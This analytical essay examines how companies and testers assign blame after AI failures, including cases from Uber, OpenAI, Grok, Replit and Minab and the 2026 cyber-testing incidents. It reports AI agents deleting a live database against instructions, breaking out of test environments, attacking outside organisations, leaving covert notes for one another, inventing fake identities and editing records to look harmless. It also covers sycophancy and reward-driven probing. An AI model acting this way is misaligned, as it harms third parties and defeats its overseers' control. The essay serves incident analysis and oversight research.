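The participants had read, as an established fact, that the developer had skipped tests that could have predicted the failure. In a real incident, someone has to discover the skipped tests, and until then the public knows mainly about the person who wasn't watching. The result fits Elish's suggestion that operators are most exposed to blame in the immediate aftermath of an accident. It also gives a company a reason to publish its account of a failure early and to leave out its own testing. However, the participants were judging a fictional bank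 theft, and none of them had a product or a job to protect.

### When blaming the operator is right

A review that never blames an operator can be as inaccurate as one that always does. The psychologist James Reason proposed a substitution test: would a comparable person in the same situation have done the same? If so, replacing the operator would leave the danger in place, and the review should look for causes in the situation. If most comparable people would have acted differently, the case for holding the operator responsible is stronger.

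The answer depends on how broadly one describes the act, and a defence lawyer will prefer a broader description than a prosecutor will. Many safety drivers would probably look away from the road on a familiar route. Vasquez had driven this one 73 times without a crash, according to a statement by the NTSB's vice chairman, and the NTSB called prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. But the NTSB also described an earlier moment on the same trip, when she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight, as a clear example of deliberate distraction. It is much less obvious that a typical safety driver would have done that.

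Operators should also be compared with people who had the same training and saw the same warnings. The two junior pilots on Flight 447 had done most of their flying in highly automated aircraft, so they had little practice in handling a stall by hand. A veteran of older aircraft might have recovered easily, but that difference would be due more to training than to the two men themselves.

Recordings are better evidence than asking colleagues what they would have done, because colleagues know the outcome and will want to think well of themselves. Uber had cameras in its test cars, but supervisors rarely watched the videos, usually only after someone had reported a problem. The 18 operators it caught therefore show that Vasquez was not the only one to break the phone rule, but not how common this was. Uber could have found out by watching 50 randomly chosen shifts. Phone use on 30 of them would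 have meant that operators mostly ignored the rule, while phone use on only one would have made Vasquez's behaviour look much more like her own choice.

Even then, the company would not be in the clear. Suppose that only one operator in a hundred is dangerously distracted on any given shift, and that 100 test cars are on the road, each with one operator. The chance that at least one car has nobody watching the road is

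1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

An act that is rare for an individual can therefore be almost routine for a company. With two operators in each car, and assuming that their distractions are independent, the chance falls to

1 − (1 − 0.01²)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

The figures are invented, and two people in a car are not really independent. They might distract each other by chatting, or the second might remind the first to pay attention, as the NTSB suggested. But the calculation shows how the prosecutor and the defence lawyer could both be right. Vasquez may have done something that most safety drivers would not do, and Uber may have run its tests in a way that made such a lapse likely to kill someone eventually.

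The substitution test also applies to companies. The question is whether a comparable company would have sent its test cars out with one person on board. Fortune (2019) reported that others, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two. Uber switched to one because a new tablet had made the second operator's job simpler and because using one person per car allowed it to run more cars. One named competitor is weak evidence of what was normal in the industry, and a fair comparison would also need to cover how closely each company watched its drivers. Uber went back to two operators when it resumed testing, but by then it knew the risk of using one.

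## Blaming the data, the code or the model

Uber could point to Vasquez because she was a separate person with her own duties. A company with no operator can point to part of its own product in much the same way, saying "the data was biased", "a code change caused it" or "the AI did it". Each explanation may be accurate, but it leaves out the people who chose that component, tested it or decided to release it.

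### Where bad data comes from

When a company blames the data, it can sound as though the data came from somewhere else. *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) examines how bad data gets into AI systems. The researchers, all at Google, interviewed 53 people in India, the United States, and East and West Africa who built AI for uses such as cancer detection and road safety. They used the term "data cascade" for a chain of events in which an early data problem causes growing trouble later. Of the interviewees, 92% had experienced at least one data cascade, and 45.3% two or more.

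| What set off the cascade | Share of interviewees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Messy physical conditions | 54.7% | A traffic camera moved slightly, and the model failed to detect violations. |
| Too little knowledge of the subject | 43.4% | A model predicted where poachers would strike, using data that left out most attacks. |
| Conflicting incentives | 32.1% | Field staff left a GPS app recording once an hour instead of every five minutes. |
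| Poor documentation | 20.8% | Collaborators changed the format of a robotics dataset, and the team lost four months of work. |

In each example someone could truthfully say that the data was bad, but the bad data usually resulted from a decision. Some developers trained eye-disease models on spotless images, which made the models perform well in tests but fail on real images with specks of dust. Interviewees said that new models won them publications and jobs, while careful data work won them little. Clients often didn't want to pay for it either. One health worker in India had stopped trying to collect good data because the pay was the same either way. Sambasivan and colleagues concluded that early precautions could often have prevented the cascades.

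The study has its own bias problem because it interviewed the people who built the models and not the nurses, farmers and wildlife patrollers who collected much of the data. A researcher whose model had failed made the complaint about the GPS app, and the patrollers might have said that nobody told them why the setting mattered. The 92% is the share of interviewees who remembered a cascade, so it doesn't show how often data is the main cause of AI failures.

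Claims that the data was at fault have since become harder to interpret. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026) extends this line of research to material that AI systems produce, including synthetic training data and one model's judgements of another's answers. If a company used an older model to generate training examples for its new one, a failure blamed on the data may have originated in the older model.

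The most direct way to justify blaming the data is to retrain the model without the suspect data, keep everything else the same, and test both versions on the same cases. The triage vendor could correct the old records of women who had heart attacks without chest pain and train the assistant again. It should train several times on each set of records, because randomness in training can make two runs on identical data give different results. Suppose three models trained on the old records miss 30, 34 and 32 out of 100 women who need urgent care, and three trained on the corrected records miss 12, 15 and 11. The vendor would have a strong case that the data mattered. If the second three missed 28, 33 and 30 instead, the vendor would have almost no evidence for blaming the data.

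An easier check is to compare the error in the data with the error in the output. If nurses had wrongly given 40% of these women a low priority in the old records, and the assistant does so for 70% of similar women, it has made the pattern worse, and something in the model or its training must explain the difference. Neither test would show whether the vendor should have noticed the problem. That depends on whether anyone had counted these patients before training began, and how much work it would have taken to count them.

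### Two explanations of an over-agreeable chatbot

OpenAI's two accounts of a 2025 failure show how much a review changes when it includes the decision to release. On April 24 and 25, the company released an update that caused GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage their anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback from users. It admitted falling short but didn't explain how the update had passed OpenAI's tests. When the second explanation came out, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recalled that he had called the first one "relatively thin".

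That second explanation, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025), described several changes that had each looked helpful, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A reward signal is a score that training uses to make some answers more likely than others. OpenAI believed that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

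The review goes beyond this data explanation. It also reports that none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy, and that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users who tried it had liked it, a decision the review calls "the wrong call". Willison compared the review to a good postmortem of a service outage.

The New York Times later published an outside account of the same release. Four employees said that users in the trial had preferred the new version and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to the Khaleej Times reprint, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The Decoder's summary of the investigation, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, adds that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone warned against the release and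 that managers put engagement first and approved it.

OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but according to The Decoder, the tone team had found the version too sycophantic. Both accounts could be true if they refer to different testers, though OpenAI's makes the warning sound much vaguer. OpenAI also said that users "liked" the update but did not mention that they came back more often, which was worth money to the company.

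The employees aren't neutral either. Anyone on a team that managers had overruled would want its warning to look clear, and the employees knew how the release had turned out by the time they spoke to reporters. Messages written before April 24 would be better evidence than either side's memory.

The Decoder reports that the older version OpenAI went back to also had sycophancy problems. If so, the April changes can explain only why the problem got worse. Something earlier must have caused the rest, and reviewing a single update will not reveal it.

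OpenAI stated its findings cautiously, calling them an early assessment and writing that each change "may have played a part". It could have tested one of the changes by retraining the model without the thumbs-up signal. That might not have been enough, because if two of the changes could each produce the flattery alone, removing only one would make no difference, and neither would appear to be a cause. To test every combination of the three changes, OpenAI would have had to train eight versions of the model, preferably more than once each.

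### The school strike in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran. It killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The US military was using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps staff plan strikes. By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings, so the public explanations come from press reports citing officials, many of them unnamed.

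The first explanations were about data and people. On March 11, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a Washington Post story that gave an intelligence error in the target list as the probable cause of the school strike in Iran. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited unnamed sources for the claim in its title. It also pointed out that public information showed a school at the site and that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance.

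A later Los Angeles Times report, summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, said the error had survived even though an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. The report said the analyst's note was missing from the picture planners worked with, and the military's systems did not pass information to each other. In September, Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported that Pentagon investigators had also named reliance on AI-assisted targeting as a contributing cause. O'Connor also cites ignored warnings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

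Palantir's denial and the investigators' reported conclusion could both be right, because software can process an old record exactly as its makers intended. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely done what they were programmed to do. But knowing that a system worked as programmed doesn't tell us who decided what it should check. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told the same reporter that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them". If he is right, the buyer and the seller both had a part in the design.

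Old data and too much reliance on AI are also compatible explanations. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence but turned it into decisions faster, with fewer chances to verify it. An out-of-date record is much less dangerous if someone has time to check it. "Over-reliance on AI" describes how people use the software, and their commanders decide how long they have to look at each target.

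Headlines can omit these distinctions. *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, a French report on a Bloomberg story, says in its summary that faulty intelligence, old images and excessive use of Maven contributed to the strike, but its headline says investigators identified Palantir's AI as the cause.

Investigators with access to the files could test both explanations. To test whether the data was at fault, they could add the analyst's note and recent images to the record and see whether the system still proposed the school as a target. To test for over-reliance, they could take other targets with equally old records and compare how often reviewers caught the problem with and without the software. If reviewers missed old records just as often when they prepared targets by hand, the software would deserve little of the blame.

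The public can't do any of this. An investigation began in March, and The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report from July that the military had put off a related intelligence review. Secrecy, workload or embarrassment could explain the delay. Meanwhile, every party with a stake in the answer can blame whatever cause suits it, and nobody outside can check.

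### Grok and the code around the model

Blaming code is convenient because a company can fix it quickly and say that the model itself was sound. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the chatbot's standing instructions. In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler, and xAI blamed an update to code that it described as separate from the underlying language model.

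Both statements could be accurate, but "unauthorised" makes the person who changed the instructions sound like an intruder, when it must have been someone able to change them. If one person could alter what a chatbot told millions of people without a second person's approval, the way the company had set up its systems allowed it. The access records would show who made the change, what permissions they had and whether the system required a review.

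The July statement usefully identifies where the change was, but a change in the code doesn't rule out a contribution from the model. The code supplied text, and the model turned it into praise for Hitler. xAI could separate the two by giving the same instructions and users' posts to several other models. If none of them wrote anything similar, Grok's training would be a contributing cause. If most of them did, the code would be close to a full explanation. Restoring the old code is a natural first step for a company, but it can't distinguish between these possibilities because the behaviour would stop in both cases.

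After the May failure, xAI promised more checks on changes to Grok's instructions. Either those checks missed the problem in the July update, or the update reached users by a route they didn't cover. A postmortem that stops at the code path can leave out which of these happened.

### When the AI "confesses"

A company can also blame the model, and sometimes the model's own output seems to support this. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. The agent deleted his live database, although he had told it to make no changes. When he asked why, it wrote that it had panicked. News reports repeated this as a confession.

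The agent also told Lemkin that he could not get the data back, but he then recovered it, so at least one of its statements about the incident was wrong. Nobody could check the claim about panic in the same way.

A language model generates an explanation the way it generates any other text, by continuing the text in its context. After the deletion, that context included a record of the destroyed database and a message from an angry user. An apology that cites a human motive is a likely continuation, whatever caused the deletion. The model can read the record of its actions, but it may have no access to the computation that produced them.

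In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's Claude models added 36 and 59. The model worked out the rough size of the answer and its last digit along separate paths, then combined them. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1, which didn't match the internal steps the researchers had found.

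Training for approval could make confessions even less reliable. A model that has learned to agree with users, as GPT-4o had, may also agree when a user accuses it of an error.

How much a confession is worth depends on how often the model would give the same one if it were untrue. Suppose investigators think it equally likely that an agent registered an instruction and ignored it, or that the instruction had dropped out of the text the agent was working from. Suppose also that the agent will admit to ignoring the instruction 90% of the time in the first case and 30% of the time in the second. After a confession, the chance that it really ignored the instruction is

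0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%

If the agent would confess 90% of the time whether or not it caused the failure, the chance that it did stays at 50% after a confession, so the confession is not evidence. Investigators can estimate the rate of false confessions. For example, they could edit a record to show the agent deleting a database that an engineer's script had deleted, then ask the agent why it did it. If it says that it panicked, its earlier confession should carry little weight.

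When investigators have to decide whether the deletion was misalignment or a mistake, reasoning that the model wrote beforehand is better evidence than an apology it wrote afterwards. The earlier reasoning could have influenced the deletion, though it too may be incomplete.

A confession also draws attention away from the agent's permissions. "It panicked" suggests a flaw in the agent's character, but an agent that can't reach a live database can't delete it, whatever its state of mind. Replit addressed permissions better than the headlines did. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would separate customers' development databases from their live ones. Putting the main blame on the model would require evidence that other models with the same access and instructions usually leave the database alone.

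### Whether people forgive an algorithm more easily

A company gains from blaming its algorithm only if the public is more forgiving of algorithms than of people. The marketing researchers Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi tested this in *When Algorithms Fail* (2021), a series of experiments in which people read about a company whose error had harmed customers. Participants reacted less negatively to the company when an algorithm had made the error than when a person had. The researchers argue that people see an algorithm as having less of a mind than a person, and so hold it less responsible for the harm.

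People were less forgiving, however, when the algorithm seemed human, used machine learning, did a subjective task or interacted with customers. A chatbot such as Grok or ChatGPT has all of these features, so the companies that run them may get much less sympathy than a bank whose software miscalculates a fee. An agent also seems more human when it writes that it panicked, which could lead people to judge the company behind it more harshly.

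In Carro and Lagnado's bank-theft experiments, people were also more lenient towards an AI than towards a human, but they did not extend this leniency to a developer who had skipped tests. Blaming the algorithm may therefore protect a company only until readers learn what it did before the release.

Neither set of experiments quite tests the excuse itself. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi compared an algorithm's error with a human's, but a company reviewing an AI failure usually has a different choice. It can write "our algorithm failed" or "we released an algorithm that we had not tested on cases like this", and both may be true of the same event. An experiment that gave half its readers the first sentence and half the second would show what the company gains by leaving out its own role.

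## Blaming the test set-up: the cyber-testing incidents of 2026

In July and August 2026, three organisations disclosed that AI models had attacked real companies or people during tests of the models' hacking skills. OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their own models. The third, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), is a government body that tests models built by other organisations. In a typical test, called capture the flag, the testers hide secret data (the flag) on a mock network and ask a model to break in and find it. They switch off some of the safeguards that would block such work for ordinary customers, to see what the model can do without them.

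If the mock network is connected to the internet, the model can attack systems outside it. The developer can then blame the test set-up, much as it might blame bad data or a code change, which makes the model it sells look sound. All three organisations explained their incidents at least twice within about three months, so readers can compare each one's first explanation with what it said once it knew more.

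### Anthropic's two accounts

Anthropic began searching its own test records on July 23, two days after OpenAI's first disclosure. It found three incidents by the next day and published an account on July 30. In each incident, a Claude model had got into a real organisation's systems during a test built by Irregular, a contractor. Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a "misunderstanding" between the two companies.

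Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model during a test.) Anthropic argued that the models believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they found were simulations.

On September 9 Anthropic changed its conclusion. It now saw two forms of misalignment in the models: biased reasoning, which meant reading the evidence selectively to justify carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task. It also disclosed a fourth incident, from January.

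| Possible cause | July 30 | September 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | They said there was no internet access and set no limits on where to look for the flag. | The same. |
| Contractor | Irregular shared in the misunderstanding and, like Anthropic, could have caught it. | Irregular had built all four tests, including the part with the configuration error. |
| Configuration | The open connection was the main cause. | The open connection was the "proximate cause". In one incident, a fault in Anthropic's own harness also stopped the model from giving up. |
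| Model | The models held a false belief, and one went to lengths that "fall short of ideal behavior". | The models showed biased reasoning and recklessness. |
| Company | Anthropic had done too little checking and monitoring. | Its tests before release had also missed the problem, and it had made a mistake in training. |

The training mistake is the most revealing addition. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident. One version's training included impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure. Anthropic had weak evidence that such tasks made models lazy, so it left them out of the second version's training. It released the second version, which scored slightly worse on alignment tests but which employees found much more usable.

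Anthropic is now "reasonably confident" that leaving out the exercises was a mistake, and believes this probably helped make Mythos 5 unusually misaligned. The released version had also learned to ask fewer unnecessary questions, so the two versions differed in more than one way. Even so, the July account described the model's behaviour as a reaction to a confusing test, whereas the September account attributed part of it to Anthropic's choice between two products.

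The later account also strengthened the case against the set-up in one respect. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its target, recognised that it could no longer solve the task and tried to stop. The fault in Anthropic's harness prevented this, and Irregular had no part in that fault. The model tried to give up seven more times before the test ended, and between those attempts it broke into a third party's machine.

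### Self-interest or haste

A sceptic would point out that the July account did not blame the product. It also closed with four differences between Anthropic's incidents and OpenAI's, all in Anthropic's favour. Anthropic had found its incidents by searching for them, its models had used an open connection where OpenAI's had broken out, the failure was mainly operational, and the newest Claude model had stopped once it realised that its target was real. The list left out Anthropic's slower detection. Its earliest known incident dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months, whereas OpenAI had traced its models' break-in about a week after it ended. Anthropic did give the April date elsewhere in the post.

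The later corrections mostly went one way too. September changed at least four things in the July account:

- There were four incidents, not three.
- What the models said about a simulation was poor evidence of what they believed.
- One model had deleted a user's account on a real company's system, which the July account had not mentioned.
- The newest model's decision to stop may have been luck, as reruns suggested.

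In all four cases the July version was more favorable to Anthropic. If honest errors were equally likely to go either way, all four would favor Anthropic one time in 16. But these four are not independent, since two came from giving too much weight to what a few transcripts seemed to show. A search that misses incidents also nearly always produces too low a count. And on September 10 Anthropic corrected two errors in its second account that had made the incidents look worse than they were. It had overstated how long a malicious package stayed online and how many systems one model had got into.

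The charitable reading is that Anthropic published quickly, a week after it started looking, and hedged. It wrote that there was no "perfectly sharp distinction" between the two kinds of failure, that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison, and that it would update the post. It then published the correction itself, which did some damage to its reputation. But the expected outside review probably encouraged the correction. Anthropic found the fourth incident while gathering transcripts for METR, the outside reviewer, and had good reason to correct itself before METR read them.

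Lack of evidence only partly explains the conclusion of the July post, in which Anthropic played down the main signs of biased reasoning it had described a few paragraphs earlier. The post quoted Mythos 5 reasoning that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, and described how the model then talked itself back into believing it was in a simulation, partly because the systems it saw showed the year as 2026. Anthropic even wrote that a human in the same position would probably have realised that this was no longer just an exercise. In July, Anthropic did not yet have the reruns that later tested whether the model's stated belief had actually guided its actions.

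Anthropic concluded that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". It had treated a model's excuse as an explanation, much as people had with the Replit agent's apology. Because the excuse was welcome, Anthropic may have accepted it too easily.

The July account largely avoided blaming outsiders. Anthropic named Irregular, but it also wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". The account shifted blame from the model to the way Anthropic ran its tests, which was also an internal cause. A company can repair a test in weeks, and customers never see it. The July conclusion therefore favoured the explanation less damaging to the company, and did so more strongly than the facts in the same post supported. This made it mildly self-serving in effect, although haste could also explain the wording.

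The September finding partly suited Anthropic's interests. The company supports a coordinated slowing of AI development and cited these incidents as one reason. By then it also had newer models that behaved better in its reruns, and faults in older models are easier to admit. But Anthropic also wrote that the newer models still did the same things "at concerning rates", and that it could not find a single root cause. It would probably not have volunteered either statement if it had only wanted to close the matter.

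### OpenAI and the warnings before the break-in

OpenAI's incident was different because its models had to break out of their test environment. In its first account, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had been "hyperfocused" on solving a hacking test called ExploitGym. They had escaped from a "highly isolated environment" through an unknown flaw in another company's software, then broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers. OpenAI acknowledged the models' part in this, called the findings preliminary, and wrote that the incident showed a need for better alignment as well as better monitoring.

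The account began, however, with the escape. Outsiders soon asked for more, including Helen Toner, the director of CSET, who said that OpenAI should share "far more details" (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). Within days Hugging Face published its own 23-page report, to which OpenAI had contributed. At about the same time, OpenAI added seven points to its first post (Fortune, 2026).

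On August 26 OpenAI published a technical report and a companion post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Together they attribute the incident to a much wider range of causes.

| Possible cause | July 21 | August 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The test asked models to pursue advanced attacks. | No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may have been impossible. |
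| Supplier | The software had an unknown flaw. | The same software had several unknown flaws. |
| Configuration | OpenAI had isolated the test and turned off some safeguards on purpose. | Agents also shared a login, and nobody was monitoring their reasoning during these tests. |
| Model | The models were "hyperfocused" on a narrow goal. | The models cheated, persisted with hopeless tasks, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals. Training had rewarded some of this. |
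| Company | Its controls needed strengthening. | It had also responded weakly to warning signs from May onwards. |

The two accounts differ most on the warning signs. According to OpenAI, agents in a training run began leaving notes for one another on an internal server on May 12. By May 26 some of the agents had reached the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden access. On June 27 a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

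On July 5, after the server failed, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it, closed the routes it knew about and resumed testing on July 7. Agents were back on the internet on July 8. The break-in at Hugging Face took place between July 11 and 13, and OpenAI did not connect the break-in to its own models until July 20.

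Knowing that a break-in followed makes these decisions look much worse. In June the people on call saw what looked like hacking during a hacking test. If most such alerts had turned out to be harmless, letting the run continue may have been a normal decision. The restart is harder to defend, because by then OpenAI knew that agents had seized control of a real internal server, which no test should involve, and it allowed two days for repairs. Even so, engineers who had not heard of the break-in would judge the restart more fairly.

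OpenAI judged itself slightly differently in its two publications. In the technical report it wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In the companion post it wrote that they "should have", and that weaknesses in how it had handled early warnings "also contributed to this incident". Only the second wording is an admission of failure, since "could have" means just that another outcome was possible. Outside lawyers took part in the response, which may explain the more careful wording in the longer technical report, but two teams of writers could also have chosen different verbs without much thought.

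OpenAI also wrote, in both documents, that the significance of the message board was "not apparent" to the leaders who handled the July incident. But the staff on call had linked a message board to ExploitGym on June 27. "Not apparent" makes it sound as if nobody had worked out the connection, when the problem was at least partly that nobody had passed on what the staff knew to the people who decided on the restart.

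OpenAI had reasons not to mention any of this on July 21. It had linked the break-in to its models only the day before, it was still repairing the flaws, and too much detail might have helped other attackers. But its responders had shut down 311 message-board directories in the first hours of July 20, and the server compromise was two weeks old. OpenAI could have said in one sentence that the same tests had caused a security incident earlier in the month, without revealing anything useful to attackers. The omission made the break-in seem to come without warning, which suited OpenAI, but it is weak evidence of a plan to conceal the damaging sequence of events, because the company published that sequence itself five weeks later.

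Some of the wording in the technical report still favors OpenAI, which describes the incident as "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The circumstances may have been rare, but the same report shows that the models' habit of probing systems outside their task had already grown during training, because they were sometimes rewarded for it.

OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. During the investigation, however, it improved its monitoring techniques using what it knew about the incident. If the current system includes those improvements, its ability to detect this incident is weak evidence that it would detect a new one.

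### The UK institute, a tester with its own stake

Whether an organisation gains from blaming the set-up depends on who built it. AISI designed its own test, so blaming the set-up was embarrassing for AISI, while blaming the model placed the cause outside the organisation. The reverse was true for Anthropic, although both were explaining the behaviour of the same model, Mythos 5.

UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on August 4, describes 122 runs of a capture-the-flag test with seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

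AISI listed four groups of causes, and three of them concerned its own choices. It had given the models open internet access without live monitoring. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty instruction had led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within its limits. The fourth cause was the agent's persistence. AISI admitted that it had once judged open access an acceptable risk and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved.

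AISI's first account was more candid than either company's, but parts of it were still self-flattering. AISI wrote that it exists to uncover this kind of behaviour, "surfacing it in a controlled evaluation". The evaluation was not very controlled, since it reached an unsuspecting volunteer on a public website, and AISI noticed only because its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic three days after the behaviour had begun. AISI also explained the missing instruction by saying that such instructions had not clearly been necessary for models with alignment training, which shifts part of the responsibility for that failure back to the developers. Scientific American reported that AISI declined its interview requests, so journalists had little chance to press it on these points.

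In its first response, Anthropic treated the incident as a problem with the tests. In a statement that appeared in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the company said the incident showed the need for "a broader conversation" about how to evaluate AI agents safely, and promised its own investigation. The statement was reasonable, and AISI had just said much the same about itself.

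The two organisations published their later accounts together on October 23, and by then both focused on the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) noted that AISI had enabled internet access deliberately and no longer does so as standard. Anthropic nevertheless called the model's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). UK AISI had earlier examined its own security, and its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) examined how alignment failures had contributed.

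This finding suited AISI and hurt Anthropic. Since they reached the same conclusion despite opposite interests, self-interest cannot easily explain it for both. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because of awareness of being in a test. The disagreement matters commercially because only better training would be a reason to trust the newer models.

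AISI's researchers also rejected the reasoning behind Anthropic's July conclusion. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise testers to count harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model has reasoned that it is in a simulation. They found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid justifications for that belief.

In August AISI wrote that its investigations "have not evidenced" any real-world harm, and that some actions had a limited real effect. By October this had become "no real-world harm was caused". Eleven more weeks of investigation may justify the firmer wording, but failing to find harm does not establish that there was none.

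In its September account, Anthropic reassured readers that Claude had "never attempted to conceal evidence of its actions" in the four incidents under review. A month earlier, AISI had reported that Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone challenged it in public. Anthropic said that its review excluded the AISI incident, so the reassurance was accurate, but a reader who remembered only the reassurance would have had the wrong idea of what the model could do.

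### What correct isolation would and would not have shown

In September Anthropic still believed that its incidents "would not have occurred" if the test environments had been properly cut off from the internet. This is almost certainly true and a good reason to fix the isolation first. As AISI put it in October, test environments have to prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

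But the claim would be just as true of any other model. Behind a sealed network, neither a reckless model nor a careful one harms outsiders, so the claim doesn't help investigators tell which kind was running. To learn about the model, they have to keep the connection open and compare how different models use it.

Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that its model is careful or reckless. On an open connection, a careful model attacks an outsider in 2% of runs and a reckless one in 20%. If the model attacks someone, the chance that it is reckless rises to

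0.5 × 0.20 / (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.02) ≈ 91%

The open connection was necessary for the attack, and the attack is still strong evidence against the model. Now suppose that the instructions also tell the model, falsely, that it is offline, and that this misleads even a careful model into attacking outsiders in 15% of runs. The chance that the model is reckless is then only

0.5 × 0.20 / (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.15) ≈ 57%

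Only the false instruction could excuse the model, but Anthropic's July account did not distinguish it from the missing isolation. The excuse is much weaker in AISI's test, because AISI had deliberately given its models internet access so they could download tools.

The AISI runs also offer a rough comparison between models on an open connection.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised action | Share |
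|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

If the open connection were the whole explanation, the shares should be more alike. Weaknesses in the comparison could account for part of the gap, though probably not all of it. Less capable models may have behaved better only because they didn't get far enough to try anything else. The runs with the faulty instruction may not have been spread evenly among the models. The runs were also not fully independent, since one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

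It may also be true that a well-behaved model would have stopped, but that doesn't excuse a company that never checked whether its test was online. Both the open connection and the model's conduct can be contributing causes. Anthropic accepts this in its September account, which describes a configuration error that exposed a second failure in the models.

For OpenAI, the appeal to correct isolation is nearly circular. Its test had no direct internet access, and its models reached the internet by defeating the barriers around them. Correct isolation would have had to withstand whatever the models tried, and OpenAI could learn how strong that was only after they had got through. It is fair to ask its engineers why they resumed testing on July 7, but the weakness of the barrier does not excuse the models that broke it.

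## Replaying the incident to find which cause mattered

Investigators can resample the recorded incident with simulated systems in place of the real ones, because it would be irresponsible to put a suspect model back on an open connection to see whether it attacks someone again. They can put the model through roughly the same situation a hundred times without it remembering earlier runs, which a hospital could never do with a nurse. This lets them test an explanation such as "it thought the target was a simulation" instead of taking it on trust.

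### How a replay works

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same record can lead to different continuations, and the incident itself is only one of them. A replay has five steps:

1. Save the transcript (everything the model read, wrote and did) and a copy of the files it was working on.
2. Choose a point in the transcript, usually just before a harmful act.
3. Change one thing in the record up to that point, and keep an unchanged version for comparison.
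4. Let the model continue many times from each version. A second language model stands in for the outside systems and makes up plausible replies to its commands.
5. Have a grader, usually another language model, judge which runs included the harmful act, then compare the rates.

The first step, replaying the incident, can fail. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a replay requires at least the transcript and files, and even these may not be enough if the model interacted with live services.

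The number of replays matters too. If a model attacks in 3 of 25 replays, its true attack rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 31%. So 25 replays are enough to tell this model from one that attacks every time, but not from one that attacks in 5% or 25% of replays.

Choosing the point is hard when the record is long. In Anthropic's most serious incident, Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, automate part of the search. They show a model its own history one piece at a time and measure how likely it is, after each piece, to take the action it eventually took. The gain from piece i is

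g(i) = log p(action | pieces 1 to i) − log p(action | pieces 1 to i − 1)

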